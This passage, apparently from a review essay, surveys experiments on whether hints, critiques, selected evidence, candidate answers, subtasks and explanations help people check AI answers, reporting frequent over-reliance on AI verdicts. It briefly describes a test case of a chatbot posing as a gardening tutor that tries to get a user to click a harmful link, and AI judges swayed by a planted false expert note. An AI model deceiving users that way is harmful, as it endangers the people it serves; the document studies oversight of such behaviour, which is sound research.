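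In the experiment, average confidence in wrong answers rose instead. Participants may have overestimated how much their searches would reveal, or read ambiguous material as support for the AI, and both would fit confirmation bias. But the material they found may also have been misleading in itself, since a question that GPT-4 gets wrong could well mislead a layperson with a search engine. A better test for confirmation bias would compare these participants with others who researched the same questions before seeing the AI's answer. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants had already taken a similar precaution. One wrote that asking for facts first "helped me not get primed into believing false answers".

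AI judges that can investigate for themselves have a similar weakness. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) had four AI models check other AIs' work, using tools to run code and inspect files. They added a false note that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In most of these reversals by the two Claude models, the judge found the right answer but deferred to the note. The lay judges in Recchia and colleagues' experiment seem more often to have failed to find the decisive evidence.

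### Which hints were any good

Experts examined the hints for the 12 questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly and judged only 39% likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Every question had at least one useful hint, but some had only one out of six. The share of useful hints was highest for surgery (10 of 18) and lowest for Lojban (4 of 18).

GPT-4 had also labeled each hint as high, medium or low priority. The experts rated about half of the high-priority hints as useful, compared with about a fifth of the others. A judge who followed all six hints had little more than three minutes for each, so one short of time would have done well to start with the high-priority ones.

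The best hints direct attention to where the answers differ. The hints about the meanings of Lojban words did this, because the two possible translations differed in a single word, and a dictionary could largely settle which was right. Another hint was about whether any "nuances or idiomatic expressions" might affect the translation, which gives a beginner almost nothing to look up.

Hints that only help people check the AI's claims can mislead them. In the contract example, a layperson might research whether an acceptance normally binds only once the other side learns of it, and whether the homeowner telephoned before the letter arrived. Both are true, so the AI's wrong answer would look better supported than before. A useful hint would direct the layperson to the special rule for letters. But an AI that missed this rule when answering the question may miss it again when writing the hints.

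### How far the result goes

GPT-4 is now old, and current models could probably write better hints. They would also make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes might be harder for a layperson to recognize. If one model can write good hints about another's answer, an overseer could also just ask it for the answer. Hints would then be most valuable where people need to confirm the answer themselves instead of trusting a second AI.

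The questions were hard for laypeople, and each had only two possible answers. Few participants had worked or trained in the relevant fields, and those few did not do significantly better. Only 12 questions tested whether people could catch the AI's errors, so the result might have been different with another set of questions. The experiments also did not test stronger methods, such as debate over several rounds, which raised lay judges' accuracy in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Recchia and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to the simple aids they tried.

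### What teachers might have expected

The failure of the hints is consistent with the finding that novices benefit from guidance. Worked examples help novices by removing the search for a solution, whereas these hints gave them up to six more searches. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the hints may have added to the mental effort of the task and led some people to follow them mechanically. Someone who already knew contract law could quickly discard the poor hints, but a novice had to research the hints to find out which were poor.

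Novices also struggle to learn from mistakes in someone else's work. *The impact of incorrect examples on learning fractions*, an experiment with 195 sixth-graders, found that only advanced students learned more from incorrect examples, while weaker students learned more from correct ones. In *Learning programming from erroneous worked-examples*, a study of 128 students, learners could find and correct errors in the form of the code, but errors in its logic were too hard for them. GPT-4's mistakes about law and surgery are more like errors of logic, since they appear in fluent, well-organized answers.

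Guided correction can work for novices when their mistakes are already known. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) tested an AI tutor that led beginners through correcting their own mistakes. Beginners resolved 64% of their mistakes, and practice with this tutor was more effective than practice in the other conditions. Explaining the right answer did not reliably teach beginners more than showing it, although they rated the explanations more effective. The tutor stepped in when a learner had made a known mistake, whereas the people checking GPT-4's answers didn't know whether there was a mistake to find.

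In Sinha's experiments on productive failure, even hints towards poor solutions seemed to help students, but the students then had a lesson on the correct solution. Recchia and colleagues' participants had no such lesson, so a misleading search could leave them with the wrong belief. No one tested them later on new questions without the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether weeks of checking answers made them better judges.

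Recchia and colleagues' materials would allow a more direct test of whether hints help laypeople catch errors. One group could receive only the hints that experts had approved, and another could receive all the hints. If the approved hints helped, the main problem would be writing and selecting good hints. If they didn't, laypeople would probably need to learn something about the subject before they could use even a good hint.

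## Experiments with evidence, critiques, candidate answers and subtasks

Recchia and colleagues gave people hints about what to look up, but people still had to find the AI's mistake themselves. Critiques, which describe the mistake, could help AI companies because the people they pay to rate the answers that models learn from miss many flaws. Researchers have since given raters other aids, including selected evidence, lists of candidate answers, and subtasks that divide the work between a person and an AI.

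### Critiques

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) reports an early experiment in which people looked for flaws in answers written by AI models and other people, with and without critiques from a model. With critiques, they reported more flaws of every type and severity. The increase was largest for minor flaws and omissions, and smaller for serious flaws and inaccuracies.

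People relied heavily on the critiques. Most of the flaws they reported with critiques came from the model, and they edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. They took about as many flaws from the model as people without help found in total. They must therefore have contributed fewer flaws of their own, although some critiques presumably named flaws they would have noticed anyway. People with critiques also rated the answers lower. This could be because they had found more real flaws or because the critiques had made them more inclined to find fault, and counting flaws can't distinguish between these explanations.

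McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained models at OpenAI to point out problems in AI-written code. Evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases where the code contained a naturally occurring error. The models also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. They found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data previously rated "flawless", although most of that data was not code.

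However, the models also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could mislead a reviewer into rejecting good code. Contractors who worked with a model caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer false ones. So the AI did most of the detecting, and the contractors mainly filtered out false alarms. A rater who can't recognize a false alarm would contribute much less.

### Fact-checking with and without a verdict

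A critique always includes a verdict, since it asserts that something is wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested whether raters do better when they see the evidence an AI has found but not its conclusion.

The raters judged whether single sentences from an AI's replies to real users were accurate. Trained fact-checkers had already determined the correct verdicts. An AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict as final. Its confidence was the share of valid attempts that reached that verdict.

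Across 1,918 sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and individual raters 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI scored 60.5%, while a majority vote of unaided raters scored 71.3%. Letting people decide these sentences and the AI decide the rest gave 89.3% accuracy overall, better than either alone. Jain and colleagues therefore tested aids on the low-confidence sentences. They compared nine aids with no aid, using a different group of about 72 people for each. The table shows the accuracy of individual raters.

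| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | No clear change | 84% | Worse |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Better | Worse |
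| Verdict only | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Evidence and reasoning, without a verdict | No clear change | Better | No clear change |
| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict gained most when the AI was right and lost most when it was wrong. They relied on it too much even though the instructions and the display warned that it could be misleading.

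Only selected evidence raised overall accuracy significantly (p = 0.023). This is weaker support than the p-value alone implies, because with nine comparisons there is roughly a one in five chance that at least one would reach this level if no aid had any effect. The pattern across the columns is more persuasive, because evidence helped when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong.

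The two opposing fact-checks were a very simple form of debate, with no rebuttals. They gave raters twice as much text to read as the next longest aid, and the AI had not been trained to argue for both sides. Raters may have mostly ignored the fact-checks, since they made little difference either when the AI was right or when it was wrong.

Whether to show a verdict also depends on how often the AI is right. If raters kept the accuracies in the table, showing them the evidence, reasoning and verdict would work better than showing only the evidence once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Above about 76%, accepting the AI's verdicts would be more accurate than either, so showing raters the verdict would be the best option only in the narrow range between those two figures.

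### Bonuses and practice

Higher rewards reduced overreliance in Vasconcelos and colleagues' maze experiments. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Among raters working without an aid, those offered the bonus scored 67.1% on the sentences that the AI had judged wrongly, compared with 61.4% for those not offered it. But the bonus didn't stop raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict from relying on them too much. Tracing a path through a maze takes only effort, but a fact-checker who tries hard may still not know which source to believe.

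Practice made a larger difference. In a later experiment with people from the same pool, unaided raters scored 74.1% on the 280 doubtful sentences, up from 67.3% and about as high as the earlier raters had scored with evidence. Evidence no longer improved accuracy significantly, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered it to 70.0% (p = 0.004). This resembles the expertise reversal seen in classrooms.

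The improvement doesn't show that raters learned anything from the aids. Many had worked on earlier rounds, with or without aids, and some had done fact-checking for other research teams. Weaker raters may also have been less likely to return.

Practice may also account for some of the improvement in the paper's best result. When people with evidence voted on the doubtful sentences and the AI decided the rest, overall accuracy reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% when the people had no aid. But the experiment with evidence came later and included people who had taken part before. In the last round, when both groups were practised, accuracy was 90.5% with evidence and 90.3% without.

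### Passages, explanations or the whole document

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with a task that needs no web search. Researchers and lawyers increasingly use AI to fill in tables of facts from documents, and someone has to check the entries. The experimenters gave 162 people such a table about three news articles on threatened animals, with details including where each study took place and what it found. About 30% of the entries were wrong, including one that placed a Scottish study in Alberta.

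A third of the participants could read the whole article, another third saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the entry, and the rest saw an AI's explanation. The last two rows of the table below are calculated from the published accuracy and acceptance rates.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
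| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Right entries accepted | About 91% | About 84% | About 98% |
| Wrong entries caught | About 74% | About 81% | About 40% |

People with explanations missed more than half of the errors, while those with passages missed about a fifth. The group with explanations was still as confident in its judgments as the other groups, and it trusted the AI that had filled in the table more. The differences in overall accuracy were not significant (p = 0.08), so a researcher who measured only accuracy and speed might have recommended the explanations.

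Part of this effect may come from how Irons and colleagues set up the explanations. They told participants that a different AI would check each entry and explain why it thought the entry was right or wrong, but they prompted that AI to justify the entry. The AI still sometimes explained why an entry was wrong, and they kept those explanations. An AI that tried to find errors might have helped more, but many commercial tools also explain their answers by justifying them.

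People who saw the passages also wrongly rejected about one correct entry in six, perhaps because the passages didn't contain everything needed to confirm it. This was more of a problem for lists and summaries than for single facts such as a location. On lists and summaries, people with the whole article were significantly more accurate than those with explanations. They were also more accurate than those with passages, but not significantly so (p = 0.08).

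### Two answers when the AI is unsure

Showing people several possible answers might encourage them to compare the answers instead of accepting the first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 122 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The questions ranged from graduate-level science to spotting deceptive chatbots. Raters saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation.

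Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it, slightly above the model's own 37.7%. Majority votes improved less, from 35.2% to 38.5%. When the model's main answer was right, raters' accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9% (p = 0.006). When that answer was wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, an increase that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

Xu and colleagues describe this as overreliance. When the model's main answer was wrong, raters adopted one of its suggestions 61% of the time. But they did no worse on those questions than people without help, so on average the suggestions don't seem to have made them miss more errors. The second suggestion was sometimes right, which may have offset some of the harm.

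The average combines gains on some questions with losses on others. Suggestions helped with questions about long stories, apparently because they gave raters something specific to look for in the text. They did harm on some tedious tasks, where raters could avoid the work by accepting a wrong suggestion. The 122 questions came from a wider set of 191. On 15 of the 191, a majority of unaided raters answered correctly, but a majority of raters given two wrong suggestions answered incorrectly. Eight of those 15 asked for facts that people could look up on the web.

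### Subtasks that lose the question

The same study tested dividing the work between a person and GPT-5-mini. The model broke each question into about nine subtasks and answered those for which its confidence was high. The person answered the rest, and the model combined the answers into a final one. Majority accuracy fell from 35.2% without help to 29.5%.

Subtasks helped with questions that require several separate facts, since a person can look up each one. On 20 such questions, accuracy rose from 45% to 55%, while the model alone scored 30%. On questions about stories, accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5%, which was also the model's score alone. People answered only about one in 200 of the subtasks for those questions, so human judgment contributed almost nothing to the result.

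With this method, all 17 answers on deception were wrong, although the task was only to judge whether a chatbot's behavior was suspicious. In one conversation, a chatbot posing as a gardening tutor tried to get the user to click a harmful link. The model divided this case into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and ground cover. None of them covered whether the tutor was deceiving the user, so a person who checked only those subtasks couldn't catch the problem.

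An AI's confidence also does not reliably show where people are needed. On some hard science questions, the model was at least 90% confident in its answer to every subtask, passed none to a person and reached the wrong final answer. On the deception questions, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

### Larger groups and more tasks

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues reported a much larger study of similar aids, with 416 raters and 3,957 questions from eight datasets. The tasks included judging whether an AI was lying, whether a household robot should carry out a plan, and which of two replies a user had preferred. Jain led this project and directed the one by Xu and colleagues, so the three studies are not fully independent.

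The researchers changed both aids to address problems found in earlier studies. Raters saw up to three candidate answers in random order, with no sign of which the AI favored or how confident it was. The AI also had to explain how each subtask related to the overall question. Three raters answered each question under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's verdict.

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with candidate answers and 64.5% with subtasks. But the error-catching rate fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with candidate answers and from 36.2% to 21.8% with subtasks. The starting points differ because the researchers measured this rate on Claude Sonnet 4.6's errors for candidate answers and on Gemini 3 Flash's errors for subtasks. On questions these models got right, raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 points with candidate answers and 11.5 points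 with subtasks. Since the models were right on about two thirds of the questions, these gains roughly cancelled the larger losses.

Raters still settled on the AI's first choice when the candidate answers were in random order. When that choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time on questions about lying and 16% on questions about users' preferences. The explanations may have revealed the AI's first choice, since an AI can presumably argue better for the answer it ranks first. Subtasks left raters little to do. On questions about different cultures, the AI had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so raters mostly reviewed its answers.

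Both aids raised accuracy by more than 30 points on one dataset, which asks when the law or medical guidance treats groups of people differently. On the held-out test questions from this dataset, unaided raters scored 37.9%, those with candidate answers 69.0% and those with subtasks 72.4%. However, the two models scored 84.5% and 72.4% on the same questions, so raters would have done at least as well by accepting the models' answers.

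Candidate answers lowered accuracy the most, by 26.3 points, on questions that require a web search. The AI that wrote the candidates could not search the web. Unaided raters scored about 80% on these questions, presumably by looking things up, and many raters with candidate answers seem to have trusted those instead. The loss on robot plans was smaller but more worrying for safety. Unaided raters judged 89.7% of detailed unsafe plans correctly, compared with 81.2% for raters with candidate answers and 84.9% for those with subtasks. Both aided groups did better on safe plans, which suggests that the aids made them more willing to approve a plan.

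### How far to trust the comparison

Shi and colleagues warn that these differences don't establish what effect the aids had. They have no record that participants were randomly assigned to conditions, and some groups were small. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, for example, so a few unusually careful raters could have made unaided judgment look better than it is.

However, a difference in ability between the groups would not easily explain the main pattern. If the unaided raters had been better, they should have done better on every kind of question, but they did worse where the AI was right. Aided raters moving towards the AI's answers would produce this pattern.

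The measure of error-catching is also indirect. It uses the questions that each model got wrong when the researchers tested it separately, but the advice that raters saw sometimes differed from those answers. Some of the 20.6% may therefore be people who accepted good advice, and the measure leaves out some errors in the advice. A direct measure would score each rater against the advice that person saw.

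The size of the voting groups can change the result. In an early version of the data, each question from one dataset had about seven raters in the unaided group and about three in the aided group. Larger groups vote more accurately, so the help appeared to reduce accuracy when it may not have. The researchers noticed this and removed the extra ratings.

### Different mistakes

For a person and an AI to do better together than either does alone, they need to make different mistakes. On 12.7% of all questions in the study by Shi and colleagues, the unaided raters were right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, compared with 65.3% for the model alone. The two models' mistakes also overlapped more with each other than either model's did with the raters', so a person added more than a second AI would have.

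Some of these differences between human and AI judgments follow a pattern. Among household tasks with clearly specified actions, people refused 48 unsafe ones that Claude accepted, while Claude refused only two that people accepted. In the study by Xu and colleagues, people noticed when a chatbot was coaxing personal information out of a user, while the AI was better at noticing suspicious links and code.

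With candidate answers, the share of questions where people were right and Claude was wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. One case shows how an aid can lead people away from a correct answer. Raters had to guess which of two replies a user had preferred. Both made the same four points about the harmful effects of music, but one ended by asking about a film the user had watched. Three unaided raters correctly chose that reply. Other raters saw a comment from the AI that the question about the film seemed out of place, and all three who saw its candidate answers chose the other reply. The film may well have come up earlier in the conversation, which neither the raters nor the AI had access to.

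Even when people's independent judgments are preserved, someone still has to decide when to use them. Shi and colleagues tried many rules for choosing between the human and the AI answer, mostly based on confidence. On average, even the best rules did 0.3 points worse than relying on whichever of the two was more accurate. Choosing by confidence had worked for Jain and colleagues because their AI was less confident when it was likely to be wrong. But they picked the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, so the rule might do somewhat worse on new ones.

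### Why evidence may work better, and where it fails

Irons and colleagues explain their result with older research on automation. Machines that gather information for people usually improve performance, while machines that also recommend a decision make people less likely to notice errors. Raters who see only passages have to read them to reach a verdict, but raters who see a verdict can accept it without reading further.

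Evidence can also be sound when the AI's conclusion is wrong. An AI might find the right web page but misread it, and a rater who sees the quotation may read it correctly. Selecting the evidence also seems to matter. When raters in the fact-checking experiment saw only search results, they spent the longest on each sentence but were no more accurate than without help. The quotations probably helped because raters didn't have to search for the evidence but still judged it themselves.

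As with hints, this works only if the AI finds the relevant evidence. An AI that doesn't know the rule on posted acceptances might quote a genuine textbook passage on the general rule, and the layperson would probably reach the AI's wrong answer without being shown that answer. They might even be more confident in it because they worked it out themselves. In the fact-checking experiment, raters with evidence still misjudged 36% of the sentences on which the AI's verdict was wrong.

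Some judgments can't be settled by quoting a passage. Whether a chatbot is manipulating someone may depend on the direction of a whole conversation, and a few extracts could hide it as thoroughly as the gardening subtasks did. The evidence in both experiments was also easy to read, since it came from ordinary web pages and popular science articles. On a graduate-level chemistry question, the decisive evidence might be a chart of a molecule's magnetic response, and a layperson might not be able to tell which answer it supports.

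## Experiments comparing AI advice with and without an explanation

Raters in Shi and colleagues' study saw several candidate answers, each with an argument, so it is unclear which part of the aid made them miss errors. In a simpler design, everyone sees the AI's answer, but only some people see the reasons for it. If people are assigned to the two groups at random, the reasons probably caused any difference between them. Chatbots usually explain their answers without being asked, and the European AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. Both practices are based on the assumption that reasons help people judge.

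### Which drug to prescribe

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, compared AI advice with and without an explanation, using 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. Each student worked through 15 cases (3,855 decisions in total), and each case had five possible drugs, one of them correct. Students divided 100 percentage points among the drugs, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. About half of the students also saw the AI's reasoning. The AI was right 73% of the time, and the students had scored 62% on similar questions without AI.

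Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. With this AI, the overall gain was 3.3 points. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would raise overall accuracy with any AI that was right more than about 44% of the time, but they would still make its errors harder to catch.

In one case, a 68-year-old man who had survived a heart attack had slightly raised LDL cholesterol and very high triglycerides, another type of fat in the blood. The AI gave atorvastatin, a statin, a 70% chance and fenofibrate 30%. It explained that statins should come first for a patient at such high risk. A student can check the test results against the case notes, but checking whether statins should come first requires treatment guidelines, which the notes don't contain.

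When the AI was wrong, explanations did more harm if it gave percentages for its top two choices (6.6 points) than if it named a single drug (3.1 points), even though percentages might be expected to make students more careful. Khanna and colleagues suggest that percentages leave some doubt, which a convincing explanation then removes.

The researchers used how far the students moved their points to calculate how accurate they must have thought the AI was. Students with explanations treated it as 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. They overrated it in both cases but trusted its wrong advice somewhat less.

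The paper attributes the harm to explanations that are equally persuasive for right and wrong advice. This equal persuasiveness is partly an assumption of the paper's mathematical model, based on the argument that an AI can't adapt its explanation to a truth it doesn't know. However, an AI's explanations could be weaker on difficult cases, where it makes more mistakes, and readers could learn something from that.

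### Laypeople and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025; published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026) contains the largest comparison of people with and without training. In the first experiment, 623 laypeople judged whether photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the verdict, some saw similar photographs, and some read an explanation written by GPT-4V, a language model that can interpret images.

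Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the AI to 75.8% with it, but people would have scored 83.3% by accepting every verdict. When people saw only the verdict and confidence, their accuracy rose by 8.6 points when the AI was right and fell by 14.6 points when it was wrong. With the written explanation, the rise was 13.4 points and the fall was 21.1 points. Similar photographs and heat maps had effects between those of the verdict and confidence alone and those of the written explanation.

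The written explanation produced the largest overall gain, 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the verdict alone, but only because the AI was right five times in six. By the same figures, the explanation would do worse than the verdict alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

The AI classified one photograph of an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. Its explanation was that the mole's two halves did not match, which is a standard warning sign. A layperson can see the mismatch in the photograph but probably doesn't know how often harmless moles are lopsided too.

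Three dermatologists graded the explanations, and laypeople were poor at noticing the bad ones. When the AI was right, laypeople trusted low-quality text more than low-quality heat maps or similar photographs. Zewe writes in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, a report on the published study, that they also found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

The second experiment asked 153 primary care doctors to name a skin disease from a photograph, a much harder task. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without the AI and about 33% with it. Wrong advice hardly lowered their accuracy. Xu, Hu and colleagues conclude that doctors' expertise protected them.

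That conclusion goes somewhat further than the evidence. Someone who is right 11.5% of the time has few correct answers to lose, so bad advice can't lower their score much. The researchers recognized that the two tasks were not comparable and gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students, who relied on the AI more. More students were "deferential", the paper's term for getting answers right only when the AI was right.

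This definition doesn't separate deference from lack of skill. Each doctor saw two or three cases on which the AI was wrong. A doctor who ignored the AI and was right 11.5% of the time would get all of those cases wrong about three times in four, and could then be counted as deferential. The same problem affects the finding that deferential laypeople were less accurate to begin with (65.8% compared with 72.5%), because people who are bad at the task are more likely to be labelled deferential whether or not they follow the AI.

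Khanna and colleagues found almost the opposite pattern among medical students. For the more competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves, explanations lowered accuracy by 12.4 points when the AI was wrong and raised it by only 3.6 points when the AI was right. With an AI that is right 73% of the time, these students would have done slightly better without explanations. Weaker students who were confident and wrong gained the most from explanations.

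These results may conflict less than they seem. Competent students start with more right answers, so they have more to lose from bad advice and less to gain from good advice. Students who start out wrong can only gain, and the doctors also started out mostly wrong because their task was hard. To find out whether expertise itself protects people, researchers would need to compare how often experts and novices abandon right answers and how often they abandon wrong ones.

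Studies of doctors often report better results than these. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, counted 34 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions. It classed 23 as positive, six as mixed, four as showing no effect and one as negative. Only six studies measured safety, of which two were positive and two were negative. An average improvement may also hide an increase in missed errors.

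### Turning down good proposals

In some settings, explanations don't improve even average performance. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane 2025) describes a field experiment in which 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 proposals for improving access to health care. GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each proposal. One group saw only the recommendations, another also saw a written rationale, and a third worked without AI.

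*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that, in a newer version of the paper, the AI's recommendations alone improved evaluators' decisions. Adding the rationale made evaluators follow the AI more often, especially when it recommended rejection, but did not improve their decisions. As a result, they turned down more proposals that an independent panel of experts would have kept. The paper describes the rationales as "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

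Wrong rejections are a serious problem at this stage, because later judges will probably never see a rejected proposal but can still drop a weak one that passes. The standard of correctness is less certain here than in the medical experiments, because it rests on the opinion of a panel that may be wrong about which ideas would succeed.

### Why text is persuasive

Psychologists have found that people often prefer longer and more detailed explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, suggest that this is likely why chatbots explain so much, since developers train them on human ratings. Readers who don't study an explanation closely may take its fluency as a sign that the answer is right, or even trust an AI more just because it gives reasons.

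Kim and colleagues had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictitious AI called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation and whether it came with links to sources. Explanations increased people's reliance on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers, though not as much as explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People given either an explanation or sources were more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, so an explanation may also discourage questions that would expose an error.

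People relied less on wrong answers when the AI's explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was none. But the researchers used contradictions the AI had produced naturally rather than adding them at random, so the questions with contradictory explanations may have differed in other ways. People will also see this cue less often if newer models contradict themselves less.

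*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared text explanations with heat maps for 85 doctors and medical students reading chest X-rays. The participants had some training in this but were not specialist radiologists. They preferred text and thought the AI with text explanations was more accurate, although both versions were right 70% of the time. When the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both.

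Careless reading doesn't seem to be the whole reason, because people spent about seven seconds longer on each X-ray when they had text than when they had no explanation. The text did most harm when the AI's conclusion was wrong but the individual statements in the text were largely correct, so checking each one would have turned up few errors. In those cases, people were about 10% more likely to agree with the AI than when they had no explanation.

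None of these experiments varied length alone. The one described next compared an AI's full reasoning with a summary of it. People accepted more answers when shown the full reasoning (64.5% compared with 58.5%) but rated it less helpful, so any effect of length on trust isn't simply due to people liking longer text.

### Reasons for and against

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, wanted participants to depend on the explanation, so they gave 125 high-school graduates problems from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants knew enough to follow the explanations but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong.

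One group saw only the model's answers. A second also saw the reasoning trace, the text the model generates before it answers, and a third saw a summary of the trace. A fourth read an explanation defending the answer, and a fifth read arguments for and against it.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
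| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations make people accept more answers, whether right or wrong, and that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. The table, whose last column is calculated from the other two, doesn't fully support this. People with traces accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones. Every kind of explanation widened the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones.

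The paper measures false trust as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was highest (47.3%) when people saw no explanation and lowest (40.9%) when they saw arguments for and against. This difference could easily be due to chance, and the ranking of the explanations is uncertain, because each group had only 25 people and the paper reports no significance tests.

Whether people found an explanation helpful was a poor guide to whether the AI was right. They called the one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time, more than any other kind. When they found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted the AI's answer 87% of the time and judged it correctly 56% of the time. When they did not find it helpful, those figures were 36% and 67%.

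The effect of explanations also seemed to depend on familiarity with the problem. People who said they couldn't solve a problem were 47% accurate with the answer alone, 51% with one-sided reasons, 57% with reasons for and against, and 59% with the full trace. People who said they knew the answer immediately were 80% accurate with the answer alone and 62% with reasons for and against. This looks like expertise reversal, but the second comparison rests on very little data because few people claimed to know any given answer.

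### Law-school logic

In the strongest result in favor of explanations, people who saw them caught more of the AI's errors and accepted more of its right answers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 university students ten logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. ChatGPT-5 answered six correctly. All four groups of students saw its answers, and three also saw additional information.

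| What students saw | Accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability for each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| Explanation by the AI | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Students with the AI's explanations scored 24 points higher than those with its answers alone. They were also the only group to score above 60%, the score they would have got by accepting every answer. Their accuracy rose both when the AI was right and when it was wrong, so greater willingness to agree can't explain the improvement. The explanations must have helped the students judge which answers were right.

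LSAT questions suit explanations unusually well. Each gives a short argument and asks, for example, which option would weaken it. Everything needed for the answer is on the page, so a careful reader can check the explanation against the argument, which is the kind of verification Fok and Weld had in mind. A student choosing a drug or a layperson looking at a mole, however, needs facts that neither the case nor the explanation supplies.

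Explanations do not always help, even when a problem is as self-contained as an LSAT question. Cohen and colleagues also tested 100 students on visual puzzles, in which they had to find the missing panel in a pattern. Seeing the AI's answer greatly improved accuracy, but adding a written explanation did not improve it further. Students who read explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, although the differences between groups were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). The researchers suggest that people find it hard to translate a verbal explanation back into shapes, whereas an LSAT question and its explanation are both in words.

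The explanations also differed in that the researchers asked the AI to explain its chosen answer for the puzzles, but to comment in a sentence or two on every option for the LSAT. A student working on the LSAT could therefore notice when the AI's comment made a rejected option sound better than the chosen one. Comments on every option resemble the for-and-against arguments that Palod and colleagues tested, and may account for much of the benefit.

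The table below shows how much an explanation changed accuracy in each experiment, in percentage points, compared with showing only the AI's answer (or, for the moles, its answer and confidence). All rows except the first are calculated from published figures.

| Task | Explanation | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs (Khanna and colleagues) | For the advice | +6.3 | −4.9 |
| Moles, laypeople (Xu, Hu and colleagues) | For the verdict | +4.8 | −6.5 |
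| Exam problems (Palod and colleagues) | For the answer | +13.6 | −3.8 |
| Exam problems (Palod and colleagues) | For and against | +7.3 | +7.3 |
| LSAT (Cohen and colleagues) | Every option | +26.7 | +20.0 |

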